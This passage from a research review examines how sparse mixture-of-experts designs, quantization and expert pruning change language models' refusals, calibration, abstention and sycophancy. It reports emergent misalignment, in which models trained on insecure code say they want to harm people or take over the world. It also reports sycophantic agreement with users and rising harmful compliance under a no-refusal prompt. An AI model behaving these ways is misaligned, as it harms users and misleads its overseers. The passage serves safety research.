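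In *MoE-RBench*, the first broad comparison, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) paired sparse models with dense ones that use a similar number of weights per token. For the safety tests, they trained the models on about 50,000 general instructions, with safety-related examples removed, then gave them harmful requests. The sparse models' replies were about as harmful as the dense models', and the smallest sparse model did clearly better than its dense partner. On average, the sparse models also did 2.41% better on deliberately tricky inputs and 1.92% better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

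The sparse models answered more factual questions correctly than the dense ones (3.7% against 1.8% in the smallest pair, for example), but most of them did slightly worse on TruthfulQA. The factual advantage is unsurprising, because a sparse model has many more total weights than a dense model with the same number of active weights. The training included no safety examples, so the study provides little evidence about whether a sparse model learns to refuse as well as a dense one.

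Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, tested finished chat models on 300 harmful prompts. In all three pairs of sparse and dense models, the sparse model gave fewer harmful replies: 7.4% against 10.8% for Qwen3, 34.6% against 75.8% for Mistral and 9.7% against 18.4% for Phi. The researchers note that this comparison was not controlled. The sparse Qwen3 model, for example, has 30 billion weights and the dense one has 4 billion. A dense Qwen3 with 32 billion weights gave harmful replies 7.6% of the time, almost the same as the sparse model. With step-by-step thinking switched on, however, the rates were 14.1% for the sparse model and 23.1% for the 32-billion-weight dense model, so size may not explain the whole difference.

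Yan and colleagues also propose a mechanism, suggesting that sparse models keep reasoning and safety in different experts. They identified the 100 neurons most often active on mathematics problems and the 100 most often active on harmful requests. The two groups shared no neurons in 83.3% of the sparse Qwen3's layers, but shared at least one in every layer of the 4-billion-weight dense model. This lack of overlap is weak evidence of separation, because each layer of the sparse model has about 98,000 neurons (128 experts with 768 each). Even with 100 neurons per group in every layer, two randomly chosen groups would share none about 90% of the time.

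Routing could also make a model less stable under random token sampling. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems at different temperatures and collected 9,360 replies.

| Model | Type | Accuracy at temperature 0, % | Accuracy at temperature 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse, instruction-tuned | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 12.1 |
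| OLMoE-7B | Sparse, pre-trained only | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Grover concludes that instruction tuning, not sparsity, determines how well a model handles randomness. Mixtral's results show that a sparse model can keep its average accuracy at a high temperature. The rest of the conclusion is less certain, because the study had no dense model without instruction tuning. OLMoE's decline was about five problems out of 240, and both sparse models ran in 4 bits while the dense one ran in full precision. Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

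### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Sparse models may also respond differently to harmful training. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world in reply to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less broad misalignment in the sparser models. They suggest sparsity as a way to contain the effect.

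Training on code might mainly change the experts that handle code and leave those that handle conversation alone, whereas in a dense model it adjusts weights that every token uses. But a correlation across three models can't establish this explanation. Three models with unrelated levels of misalignment would fall in the predicted order one time in six, and a correlation across three points has to exceed 0.997 to reach the usual threshold for significance. The models also come from three developers with different post-training, and Mixtral, which uses the largest share of its experts per token, is over a year older than the other two.

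A larger study, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), suggests the opposite. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They scored replies from 0 to 10 for alignment and ran the experiment with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both sparse, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. The insecure code lowered DeepSeek's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than the secure code did, and Qwen's by 1.0 and 1.2. The largest dense model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed a significant effect with only one seed.

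Misalignment correlated with total size at 0.67 across these models and GPT-4o, whose size the researchers estimated. After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Their results rule out that sparsity reliably prevents emergent misalignment. But none of the open models above 200 billion weights was dense, so the results can't show whether a dense model of that size would have been more misaligned. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models in the workshop paper, was better aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, which suggests that individual models can be unusual enough to distort a comparison of three.

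### Whether a disposition resides in particular experts

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, looked for sycophancy inside OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and a Granite model from IBM. They used multiple-choice questions in two versions, one in which the user states an opinion and one without it. Let $s$ be how strongly the model favours the answer that agrees with the user over the other answer. The effect of the opinion, which they call belief push, is

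$$\Delta = s_{\text{opinion}} - s_{\text{no opinion}}$$

If $s$ is −1 without the opinion and 2 with it, the push is 3. A model that would have agreed with the user anyway has a push of zero, so ordinary agreement doesn't count as sycophancy.

To find which parts of a model help cause the effect, the researchers swapped internal activity between two versions of a question, one with an opinion and one without. If inserting a part's activity from the no-opinion version into the opinion run weakens the effect, that part helps cause it. They also tested whether a part's activity from the opinion version could create the effect in a run without an opinion.

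The parts linked to sycophancy were all in the later half of each network. They included eight attention heads and five experts in OLMoE, and thirteen heads and six experts in Granite. Qwen had ten such heads but no experts whose routing differed. Its shared expert runs for every token, so comparing routing can't detect that expert's role. Sycophancy in these models therefore depends on some experts but also on attention, which has no router.

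Hassani and colleagues then tried five ways to reduce the push. One changed the router so that it avoided the experts associated with the user's opinion. The others left routing alone. Let $\hat{d}$ be the direction, with length 1, in which an opinion moves a part's output $o$. Constant subtraction removes the same amount every time, while conditional subtraction removes an amount that depends on how far the output already lies along that direction:

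$$o \leftarrow o - c\,(o \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

With $c = 1$, this deletes only the component along $\hat{d}$. With a learned gate, training determines how much to remove from each part. The table gives the percentage of the push each method removed. A negative number means the push grew.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be objective | −29 | −8 | −24 |
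| Changed routing | 39 | 23 | 41 |
| Constant subtraction | 42 | 31 | 38 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77 | 87 | 60 |
| Learned gate | 90 | 63 | 32 |

Changing the routing removed less than half the push and lowered GSM8K scores to between 68% and 85% of their original level. This suggests that what the parts compute matters more than which experts the router selects. Hassani and colleagues also cite studies that traced sycophancy to particular attention heads in dense models, so sycophancy can be concentrated in a few places even without a router.

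The 90% figure is for the best of the three models. The learned gate also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to between 82% and 89% of their original level. Constant subtraction kept 92% to 99% of the MMLU score. It removed much less of the push than the gate did in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, but slightly more in Granite. All the edits act only when the model picks an answer, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce sycophancy in a real conversation.

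Several studies cited in *SafeStart* have found that safety can also depend heavily on a small number of experts. In response, *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the shared experts, which run regardless of which other experts the router picks. DeepSeek's models since V2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 all have shared experts. *SEAL* uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies to train the model to prefer the safe ones, changing only small additions to the shared experts that amount to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model's weights.

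Across four models, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60%, and average scores on five benchmarks fell by at most 1.4%. Neurons linked to safety initially made up a somewhat smaller share of the shared experts than of the other experts, with ratios between 0.63 and 0.89. Meng and colleagues therefore show that training can put safe behaviour in the shared experts, which always run, but not that ordinary post-training puts it there.

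### Running fewer experts per token

Some operators make a finished sparse model faster by using fewer experts than the developer intended. The effect of this change can be tested with a proper control, unlike in a comparison of sparse and dense models, because the same model can also run with all its chosen experts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two thirds of the chosen experts in seven models and gave each version 472 harmful requests. When the models handled eight requests at a time, generation was 15% to 28% faster on the six models they timed.

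Under a standard prompt telling the models not to refuse, three of the changed models gave harmful replies more often than their unchanged versions did. The share of harmful replies rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. In two others, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the harmful share fell by 5.3 and 4.2 points. Reruns of the unchanged models never differed by more than 2.75 points, so noise doesn't explain these shifts. Two people who read replies from Qwen1.5-MoE without knowing which version wrote them put its increase at 13.6 points, counting only clearly harmful replies. This model's rate did not change on plainly worded harmful requests.

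In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies became harmful and about 14 became safe, so the churn was about 24%. Of the 101 replies that became harmful, 92 differed from the original at the first token. Using all the chosen experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that, reduced the three increases to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. This kept at least 85% of the speedup at batch sizes of 8 and 32.

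In two of the three models that refused less after experts were dropped, the reduction in the experts' total weight seems to matter more than the loss of particular experts. Suppose a model gives its four chosen experts weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 without rescaling them. Dropping the last reduces the total from 0.60 to 0.55, so the experts as a group contribute less to the layer's output. Of the seven models, the three that became more compliant are the only ones that don't rescale. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept every expert but reduced the total weight by as much as dropping experts had, harmful replies increased in all three. When they dropped experts but restored the total, harmful replies increased only in Qwen1.5-MoE.

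### Removing or merging experts

Using fewer experts per token saves time but not memory. To save memory, a developer can delete some experts or merge several into one by averaging their weights. Deletion leaves the remaining experts and their routing unchanged, while merging changes the experts and can also disrupt the routing. *PRIME* (2026) found that after merging with one method, HC-SMoE, the router sent most tokens to a few experts.

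Merging can also reduce accuracy considerably. In one model tested in *REAP the Experts* (2025), compressing the experts by 25% lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 72.1% to 66.0% with HC-SMoE and to 61.8% with another merging method. Losses this large would probably deter an operator from merging before refusal became a concern.

There is much less evidence about what happens to safety. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared compression methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 21-billion-weight model from the ERNIE family. Merging with HC-SMoE caused the most instability in fairness and safety tests. Quantization was generally steadier but still had some effect. Some heavily pruned copies looked less erratic on fairness benchmarks even though their replies to the same prompts had drifted further from the original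 model's. The amount of safety-related data used also strongly affected the results of compressing experts.

*RAZOR* (2026), which presents a method for deleting experts, warns that deletion can change a model's safety-related replies even when overall performance holds up. It adds that a copy isn't shown to be safe by agreeing with the original model on safety-related prompts, since the original may have answered badly. The field lacks a paired test of refusal and over-refusal on copies with deleted experts, like the one Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran for temporarily skipped experts.

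### What a matched sparse and dense pair would show

Developers of sparse models still have little guidance on how their design choices affect behaviour. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, point to a lack of consensus even on basics such as the number and size of experts. Released models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effects of these choices, so researchers would have to train models specifically to study them.

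To test whether routing affects behaviour, a sparse model should be compared with two dense models, one with as many weights as the sparse model uses per token and one with as many as it has in total. All three would get the same pre-training text and post-training, and each would be trained several times. If the sparse model's refusals resembled those of the larger dense model but not the smaller one, its total size would be the likely explanation. If they differed from both in the same direction, routing would be a more likely explanation. If the three models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model do, the case that training sets behaviour would be much stronger.

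The same models could test whether sparsity limits emergent misalignment. Researchers would train each on insecure code and measure the rate of misaligned replies $M$ before and after. The effect of sparsity is then

$$(M_{\text{sparse}}^{\text{after}} - M_{\text{sparse}}^{\text{before}}) - (M_{\text{dense}}^{\text{after}} - M_{\text{dense}}^{\text{before}})$$

If the rate rose from 1% to 4% in the sparse model and from 1% to 10% in a dense one, the effect would be −6 percentage points. Subtracting the starting rates matters because the two models may not start out equally safe.

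Another approach, which takes less compute, starts from a trained sparse model. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-30B-A3B into a dense model with 3 billion weights. In each layer they selected 8 of the 128 experts and joined them into one ordinary feed-forward network. They then trained the resulting model on about 4 billion tokens to imitate the original. They measured accuracy but not refusal. Comparing the dense model directly with the original also would not isolate the effect of routing, because the dense model lost 120 experts per layer as well. A fairer comparison would be with a small sparse model trained to imitate the same original on the same text.

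## Calibration and the willingness to withhold judgement

A language model can express uncertainty through the probabilities it assigns to tokens, a confidence level it states in words, or a decision not to answer. Operators rely on these signals, for example by sending every answer below 70% confidence to a person for checking. A quantized copy can be as accurate as the original but report different confidence levels, so the same threshold may send too many or too few answers for checking.

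Even in an uncompressed model, stated confidence can diverge from the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked both during conversations about trivia questions. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose while the stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases. Phi-4 showed a different pattern. Whether a model withholds an answer also depends on a confidence threshold, according to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). If quantization lowered that threshold, the quantized model would answer questions that the original declined to answer, even if its confidence were unchanged.

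### Confidence in token probabilities

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to make 4-bit copies of 13 pre-trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, then tested them on six sets of common-sense questions. To score an answer, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens and compared the result with those of the other options. The table gives results for the models with about 7 billion weights on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a short text.

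| Model | Probability of the true answer, % | Average confidence in the chosen answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.2 → 45.2 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| OPT | 50.4 → 49.8 | 96.5 → 96.5 |
| Mistral | 61.1 → 59.7 | 96.9 → 96.9 |
| LLaMA | 56.8 → 53.7 | 96.8 → 96.5 |

The copies gave the correct answer less probability than the originals did, but were about as confident in the answers they chose. LLaMA's calibration error on this set rose by 4.1 points, from 37.8. Calibration error also rose in most of the other tests, though it fell by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model was already unsure.

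Some of the calibration figures are doubtful. On a set of story endings, Mistral was right 78.9% of the time with an average confidence of 95.2%, yet its reported calibration error is 4.8 points. The standard formula can't give an error smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is about 16 points here. The confidence figures in the table don't depend on how the calibration error was calculated.

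Singh and Sajjad tested five models of 3 to 7 billion weights and saw no drastic change in calibration at 4 and 8 bits. Calibration error rose or stayed level for two Qwen models and tended to fall for Mistral-7B. Most changes in confidence were small, but Llama-2-7B's confidence at 4 bits fell by 13% on a test of toxic language and 11% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

The two studies measured different things. Singh and Sajjad measured the model's confidence in the answer it chose, which also hardly changed in the HellaSwag results above. They also restricted answers to a single token, whereas HellaSwag's endings are many tokens long, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities exaggerates small preferences. If an ending has only one rival, and each of its 20 tokens is 1.2 times as probable as the corresponding token in the rival, the whole ending is about 38 times as probable and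 gets 97% of the total. Confidence that close to the maximum has little room to show a change. On BoolQ, where answers are short, the 4-bit LLaMA's confidence in its chosen answer fell from 75.8% to 69.0%.

Singh and Sajjad also used a different quantization method, NF4 at 4 bits, but this probably matters less. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 4-bit NF4 and GPTQ on eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using nine sets of questions. Both methods usually harmed calibration. Calibration error was higher than the original model's in 67% of cases with NF4 and in 65% with GPTQ, when GPTQ used the same source of sample text as in Proskurina and colleagues' study. Accuracy was lower in 85% and 83% of cases, respectively.

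The remaining disagreement is partly due to different standards. Proskurina and colleagues asked whether a change was statistically significant, and a drop of one point can be significant when there are thousands of questions. Singh and Sajjad asked whether any change was large enough to discourage people from using quantized models.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For an operator who wants to catch a model's mistakes, its average confidence matters less than whether its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether quantization changes the subjects in which a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Cacioli gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to a 16-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 5-bit (Q5_K_M) copy, and measured confidence as the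 average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

Cacioli used two measures. One was AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The other comes from the psychology of self-knowledge and tries to allow for how hard the questions are. It starts from $d'$, here a measure of performance on the questions themselves. It then asks what $d'$ an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's does. That value is called meta-$d'$, and

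$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence is as informative as expected from its performance, and a lower ratio means it is less informative.

| Subject | $d'$, 16-bit → copy | M-ratio, 16-bit → copy | AUROC, 16-bit → copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.56 → 0.89 | 1.54 → 0.61 | 0.680 → 0.710 |
| History | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.672 → 0.669 |
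| Geography | 0.65 → 0.41 | 0.80 → 1.21 | 0.668 → 0.629 |
| Science | 0.46 → 0.37 | 1.44 → 1.35 | 0.643 → 0.619 |

Arts went from the best subject to the worst by M-ratio, while the order by AUROC did not change. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio orders. The value calculated from the ranks is −0.2, but the difference does not matter with only four subjects. Cacioli concludes that the model kept its basic ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the M-ratios moved because quantization changed $d'$ by different amounts in different subjects.

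That seems right, though neither result is strong. M-ratio divides by $d'$, so it is unstable when $d'$ is small, and several of the $d'$ values here are below 0.5. $d'$ also doesn't follow accuracy here. The 16-bit model was right more often in science than in arts (69.6% against 64.7%) but had a lower $d'$ in science. The AUROC order was stable partly by luck, since history and geography differed by only 0.004 in the 16-bit model. Four subjects would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24.

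Cacioli found the effect by accident. In an earlier test of the quantized copy, science had been the model's weakest subject by M-ratio, so Cacioli trained the model on science questions and then tested the result at 16-bit precision. At that precision, science was already one of the strongest subjects, and the training brought no improvement. A developer who tests one version and repairs another could make the same mistake.

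### Confidence stated in words

Evidence on stated confidence comes mainly from a small model that reads images. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked the 2-billion-weight model Qwen2-VL to name the food in 100 photographs and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Each version of the model gave 1,900 answers, because the test used every photograph in its original form and in 18 damaged forms, such as blurred or darkened.

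| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 90.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| Replies that gave a confidence, % | 99 | 64 | 100 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points, but more than a third of its replies no longer included a confidence and gave only the name of the dish. When the original model gave a confidence, the number was nearly useless for finding mistakes, although its calibration error was just 0.011. The stated confidence was usually about 90%, and the model was right about 90% of the time.

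Part of the large fall in the AUROC of token probabilities, from 0.95 to 0.80, may come from the change of format. Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. When a reply begins directly with the name of a dish, the probability of its first token also reflects how likely the model was to begin with the requested word "Answer". Mixing replies in the two formats would make the probabilities less informative about whether an answer is correct, even if the model recognised food as reliably as before. The estimates also depend on few distinct mistakes, because there were only 100 photographs and about 10% of the answers were wrong.

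Ferdous also tested a rule an operator might use, which accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. Ferdous set the threshold so that the quantized small model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to damaged ones. Under strong glare, the small model still answered 12% of all photographs wrongly with confidence above the threshold, while the 4-bit 7B model gave no such answers. With a fixed amount of memory, a larger quantized model was therefore the better choice for confidence as well as accuracy, though the study had no 16-bit 7B model to show how quantization had affected the 7B model.

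### Choosing "cannot be determined"

When a text doesn't contain the answer to a question, a good model replies that the answer can't be determined. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes many such questions. They typically describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave 12,148 of these questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights). They tested each model at 16 bits and in copies reduced to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and ran every question five times with a little randomness.

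On average, the models chose "unknown", the correct answer, 76.4% of the time at 16 bits and 63.1% at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Rath and Maliakkal also took the questions on which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five runs, and counted how many the quantized copy gave a stereotyped answer to at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
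|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the 21.1% amounts to 2,188 of 10,393 questions. Random sampling can't explain much of this, because it also affects the 8-bit copies, which changed their answers on fewer than 1% of questions. The changes were also consistent. On questions where their answers changed, the 3-bit copies gave the stereotyped answer in roughly nine runs out of ten, judging by the averages Rath and Maliakkal report.

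However, this count, like the share of refusals lost, covers changes in only one direction. In cases where the original nearly always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit copies chose it less often, 70.6% of the time instead of 95.8%. Perplexity did give a warning at 3 bits, at least for Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen, so Mistral at 4 bits is the better example of a change that a quality check would miss.

Rath and Maliakkal believe that quantization removes caution learned in post-training and lets stereotypes from pre-training through. Wee and colleagues make a similar argument about refusal. Rath and Maliakkal's averages support the loss of caution better than the return to stereotypes. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points and the share of stereotyped answers rose by 6.7, so the share naming the person who didn't fit the stereotype must have risen by 6.6. When a quantized copy stopped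 saying "unknown", it was about as likely to pick either person. Among answers that named someone, the stereotyped share fell from 74% to 66%.

The test used only unanswerable questions, so it also can't show whether the copies became worse at recognising such questions or just less willing to withhold judgement. Suppose an original withholds judgement on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, and its copy does so on 65% and 4%. The $d'$ used earlier for refusal is about 2.1 for both. The copy can tell the two kinds of question apart as well as the original can, but it has a higher threshold for withholding judgement.

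*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) did include answerable questions, and found that quantization made some models withhold judgement more often and others less. Of 50 combinations of model and quantization method, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the unquantized model, but 20 of those 26 also declined more often to answer questions that they could have answered. The largest change was in an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B, which withheld judgement 11.3 points more often when it should and 16.0 points more often when it shouldn't. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B gave more biased answers and withheld judgement needlessly less often in all 11 social categories. So lower precision doesn't always make a model too quick to judge, and a copy can look less biased simply because it answers fewer questions.

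Yang and colleagues found large changes on a more neutral task, in which a model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The 4-bit copies made with GPTQ, using sample text from Wikipedia, agreed with their originals on only 74.5% of these decisions. The share of questions that a copy treated as answerable differed from the original's by 22.7 percentage points on average. This shift is nearly as large as the 25.5% of decisions that changed, so most changes within a copy went the same way, whereas flips in ordinary benchmark answers largely cancel out.

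### Recalibration after quantization

The usual repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. If $z_k$ is the model's score for option $k$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options and $T = 2$, a confidence of 80% becomes 67%. But the highest-scoring option stays the same at any temperature, so adjusting the temperature can't restore an answer that quantization has changed, including an "unknown" that the model no longer gives.

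More flexible repairs can change a copy's answers, but not necessarily back to the original model's. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues found that one such repair raised the copies' accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered their agreement with the originals from 82.5% to 77.7%. An operator who had tested the original thoroughly might prefer the less accurate copy because it behaves more like the original.

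Their own method acts before quantization, by changing the sample text that GPTQ uses. They give the original a pool of questions and score its doubt about each as

$$b = 1 - (p_1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its two favourite options. A split of 51% to 49% scores 0.98, and 95% to 5% scores 0.10. When three quarters of the 128 samples were high-doubt questions and the rest ordinary material, agreement on whether a passage contained the answer rose from 74.5% to 85.0%. The shift in the share treated as answerable fell from 22.7 points to 10.0. Using only high-doubt questions worked less well, with 80.8% agreement. On questions that all had answers, the three-quarters mix did slightly worse than milder ones, so the best sample depends on which behaviour the operator wants to keep.

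Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, adjusted the settings for generating text. They found that quantization spreads a model's probabilities over more tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B was on average as uncertain as the original at 0.74. Lowering the copy's temperature corrects this at most positions in the text. At a small share of positions, the copy and the original rank different tokens first, and raising the temperature, not lowering it, makes the copy more likely to choose the original's top token. These positions account for most of the difference between the two models.

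The researchers therefore searched for the temperature and the cutoff for improbable tokens that brought the copy's probabilities closest to the original's, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. The search gave a temperature of 1.01 with no cutoff. With these settings, the copy's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 51.0%, compared with 23.7% at the original's settings and 33.8% at the settings Qwen recommends for its quantized releases. Much of the gain came from a reduction in endless repetition, as the share of replies that hit the length limit fell from 89.0% to 47.5%. Because the method only fits the copy to its original, it reveals little about whether the copy's confidence matches how often it is right.

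### Uncertainty in the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router picks a fixed number of experts for each token, however close their scores are. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, argues that this makes such models overconfident. Li added noise to the router inputs of an IBM Granite model that has 3 billion weights and uses 8 of 40 experts per token. In one test, about six of the eight chosen experts stayed the same when noise was added (an overlap score of 0.65).

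The noise may not have been small, although Li describes it that way. In the layer-by-layer analysis, the noise in each of a vector's 1,536 numbers was typically 1% of the whole vector's length. The combined noise was therefore about 39% of that length ($0.01 \times \sqrt{1536}$), far more than 8-bit rounding would typically cause.

The proposed remedy treats the router's scores as uncertain. Software draws $S$ sets of scores $\ell^{(s)}$ from a bell curve whose centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ the model has learned, runs the experts that each set selects, and averages the predictions:

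$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\bigl(y \mid x, \ell^{(s)}\bigr), \qquad \ell^{(s)} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The average is less confident when small changes in the scores would change the answer. The table compares the ordinary router with the best-calibrated version.

| Questions | Accuracy, % | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 74.6 → 74.0 | 0.252 → 0.015 |
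| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.2 → 88.0 | 0.201 → 0.012 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 85.0 → 88.4 | 0.223 → 0.013 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 55.0 → 49.4 | 0.183 → 0.022 |

These are large improvements, although accuracy in medicine fell by 5.6 points. They don't show that routing caused the problem, because the new routers had extra training and there was no dense model for comparison. Overconfidence also can't fully explain the starting calibration errors. The reported error on ARC-Challenge is 0.201, but a model that is right 88.2% of the time and always claims to be certain has an error of only 0.118. At least part of the reported error must come from underconfidence or a fault in the measurement.

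*Variational Routing* (2026) develops the same approach and reports better calibration with less than 1% extra computation. It too covers only multiple-choice questions. If the method also works on longer answers, it would improve the calibration of sparse models with little extra computation, whether or not routing had made their calibration worse.

### Gaps in the measurements

No published study appears to have compared the stated confidence of a range of text-only chat models before and after quantization. Stated confidence, whether a number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", is the only kind that most users see. Nearly all the evidence on withholding judgement comes from tests that list "unknown" as an option. A model that picks "unknown" from a list might still invent an answer in open conversation, where no such option is listed.

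There is also little research on models above 13 billion weights, or on how compressing the key-value cache or running fewer experts per token affects calibration. Cache compression could matter most in long documents, because a model that has lost the relevant passage should become less sure of its answer. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

One experiment could cover much of this. Researchers would give a model and its cheaper versions the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, let them reply freely, and record token probabilities, stated confidence and whether each reply withholds an answer. They would also run the original model twice to see how much its results vary between runs.

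## Sycophancy, personality and the stability of character across versions

Studies can measure refusal and calibration as rates and compare them between two versions of a model. Character is harder to measure because one version could be less patient or more eager to please than the other without giving any clearly wrong replies. The difference would only show over many conversations, and conversations vary even when the model stays the same.

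### Why character is hard to compare

Many studies of character give models questionnaires written for people, in which they rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. These are quick to run and score, but the answers may not predict how a model behaves. A model can rate itself as patient and still become curt when a user repeatedly rejects its work.

Answers also depend on wording, especially in small models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compared standard questionnaires with reworded versions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored similarly on both, while the scores of ChatGLM3-6B and Llama-3.1-8B differed noticeably. The small models' scores also varied more. On a test of five broad traits, Llama-3.1-8B's average scores were between 34 and 42, with standard deviations of about 3 points. With that much variation, two runs of an unchanged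 model would often differ by 4 or 5 points. A single run of a quantized copy would have to differ from a single run of the original by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Sycophancy test results also depend on how the user's message is worded. *SyPS* (2026) found that some models treat the same situation quite differently depending on whether the user seeks validation, applies emotional pressure or asks for an honest view. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, models adopted an answer 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points more often across five tests when the user's objection proposed it. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025) found that how well models keep an assigned personality in dialogue depends heavily on which models are talking and in what setting, so an assigned personality is not a fixed point of comparison either.

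### Personality tests of quantized models

The TRAIT test, from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), tries to measure something closer to behaviour by describing detailed situations and offering responses that express a high or low level of one of eight traits. *Precision Shapes Personality* (2025) used TRAIT to test five models with fewer than 1 billion weights at several precisions. The 4-bit format NF4 caused the largest shifts and an 8-bit format caused smaller ones, while 16-bit formats stayed closest to the original. Extraversion, conscientiousness and narcissism shifted most, and openness and Machiavellianism were more stable.

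One would expect that order of formats if larger rounding errors change more answers. But the shifts may not exceed the difference between two runs of the same model, which is likely to be large at this size. Lost ability may also explain part of the shifts. Models this small tend to lose a lot of accuracy at 4 bits, and TRAIT found that scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, narcissism and Machiavellianism correlated with some ability benchmarks. A copy that understands the situations less well might therefore seem to have a different personality. But this explanation fits only two of the three traits that shifted most, and if it were right, Machiavellianism should have shifted too.

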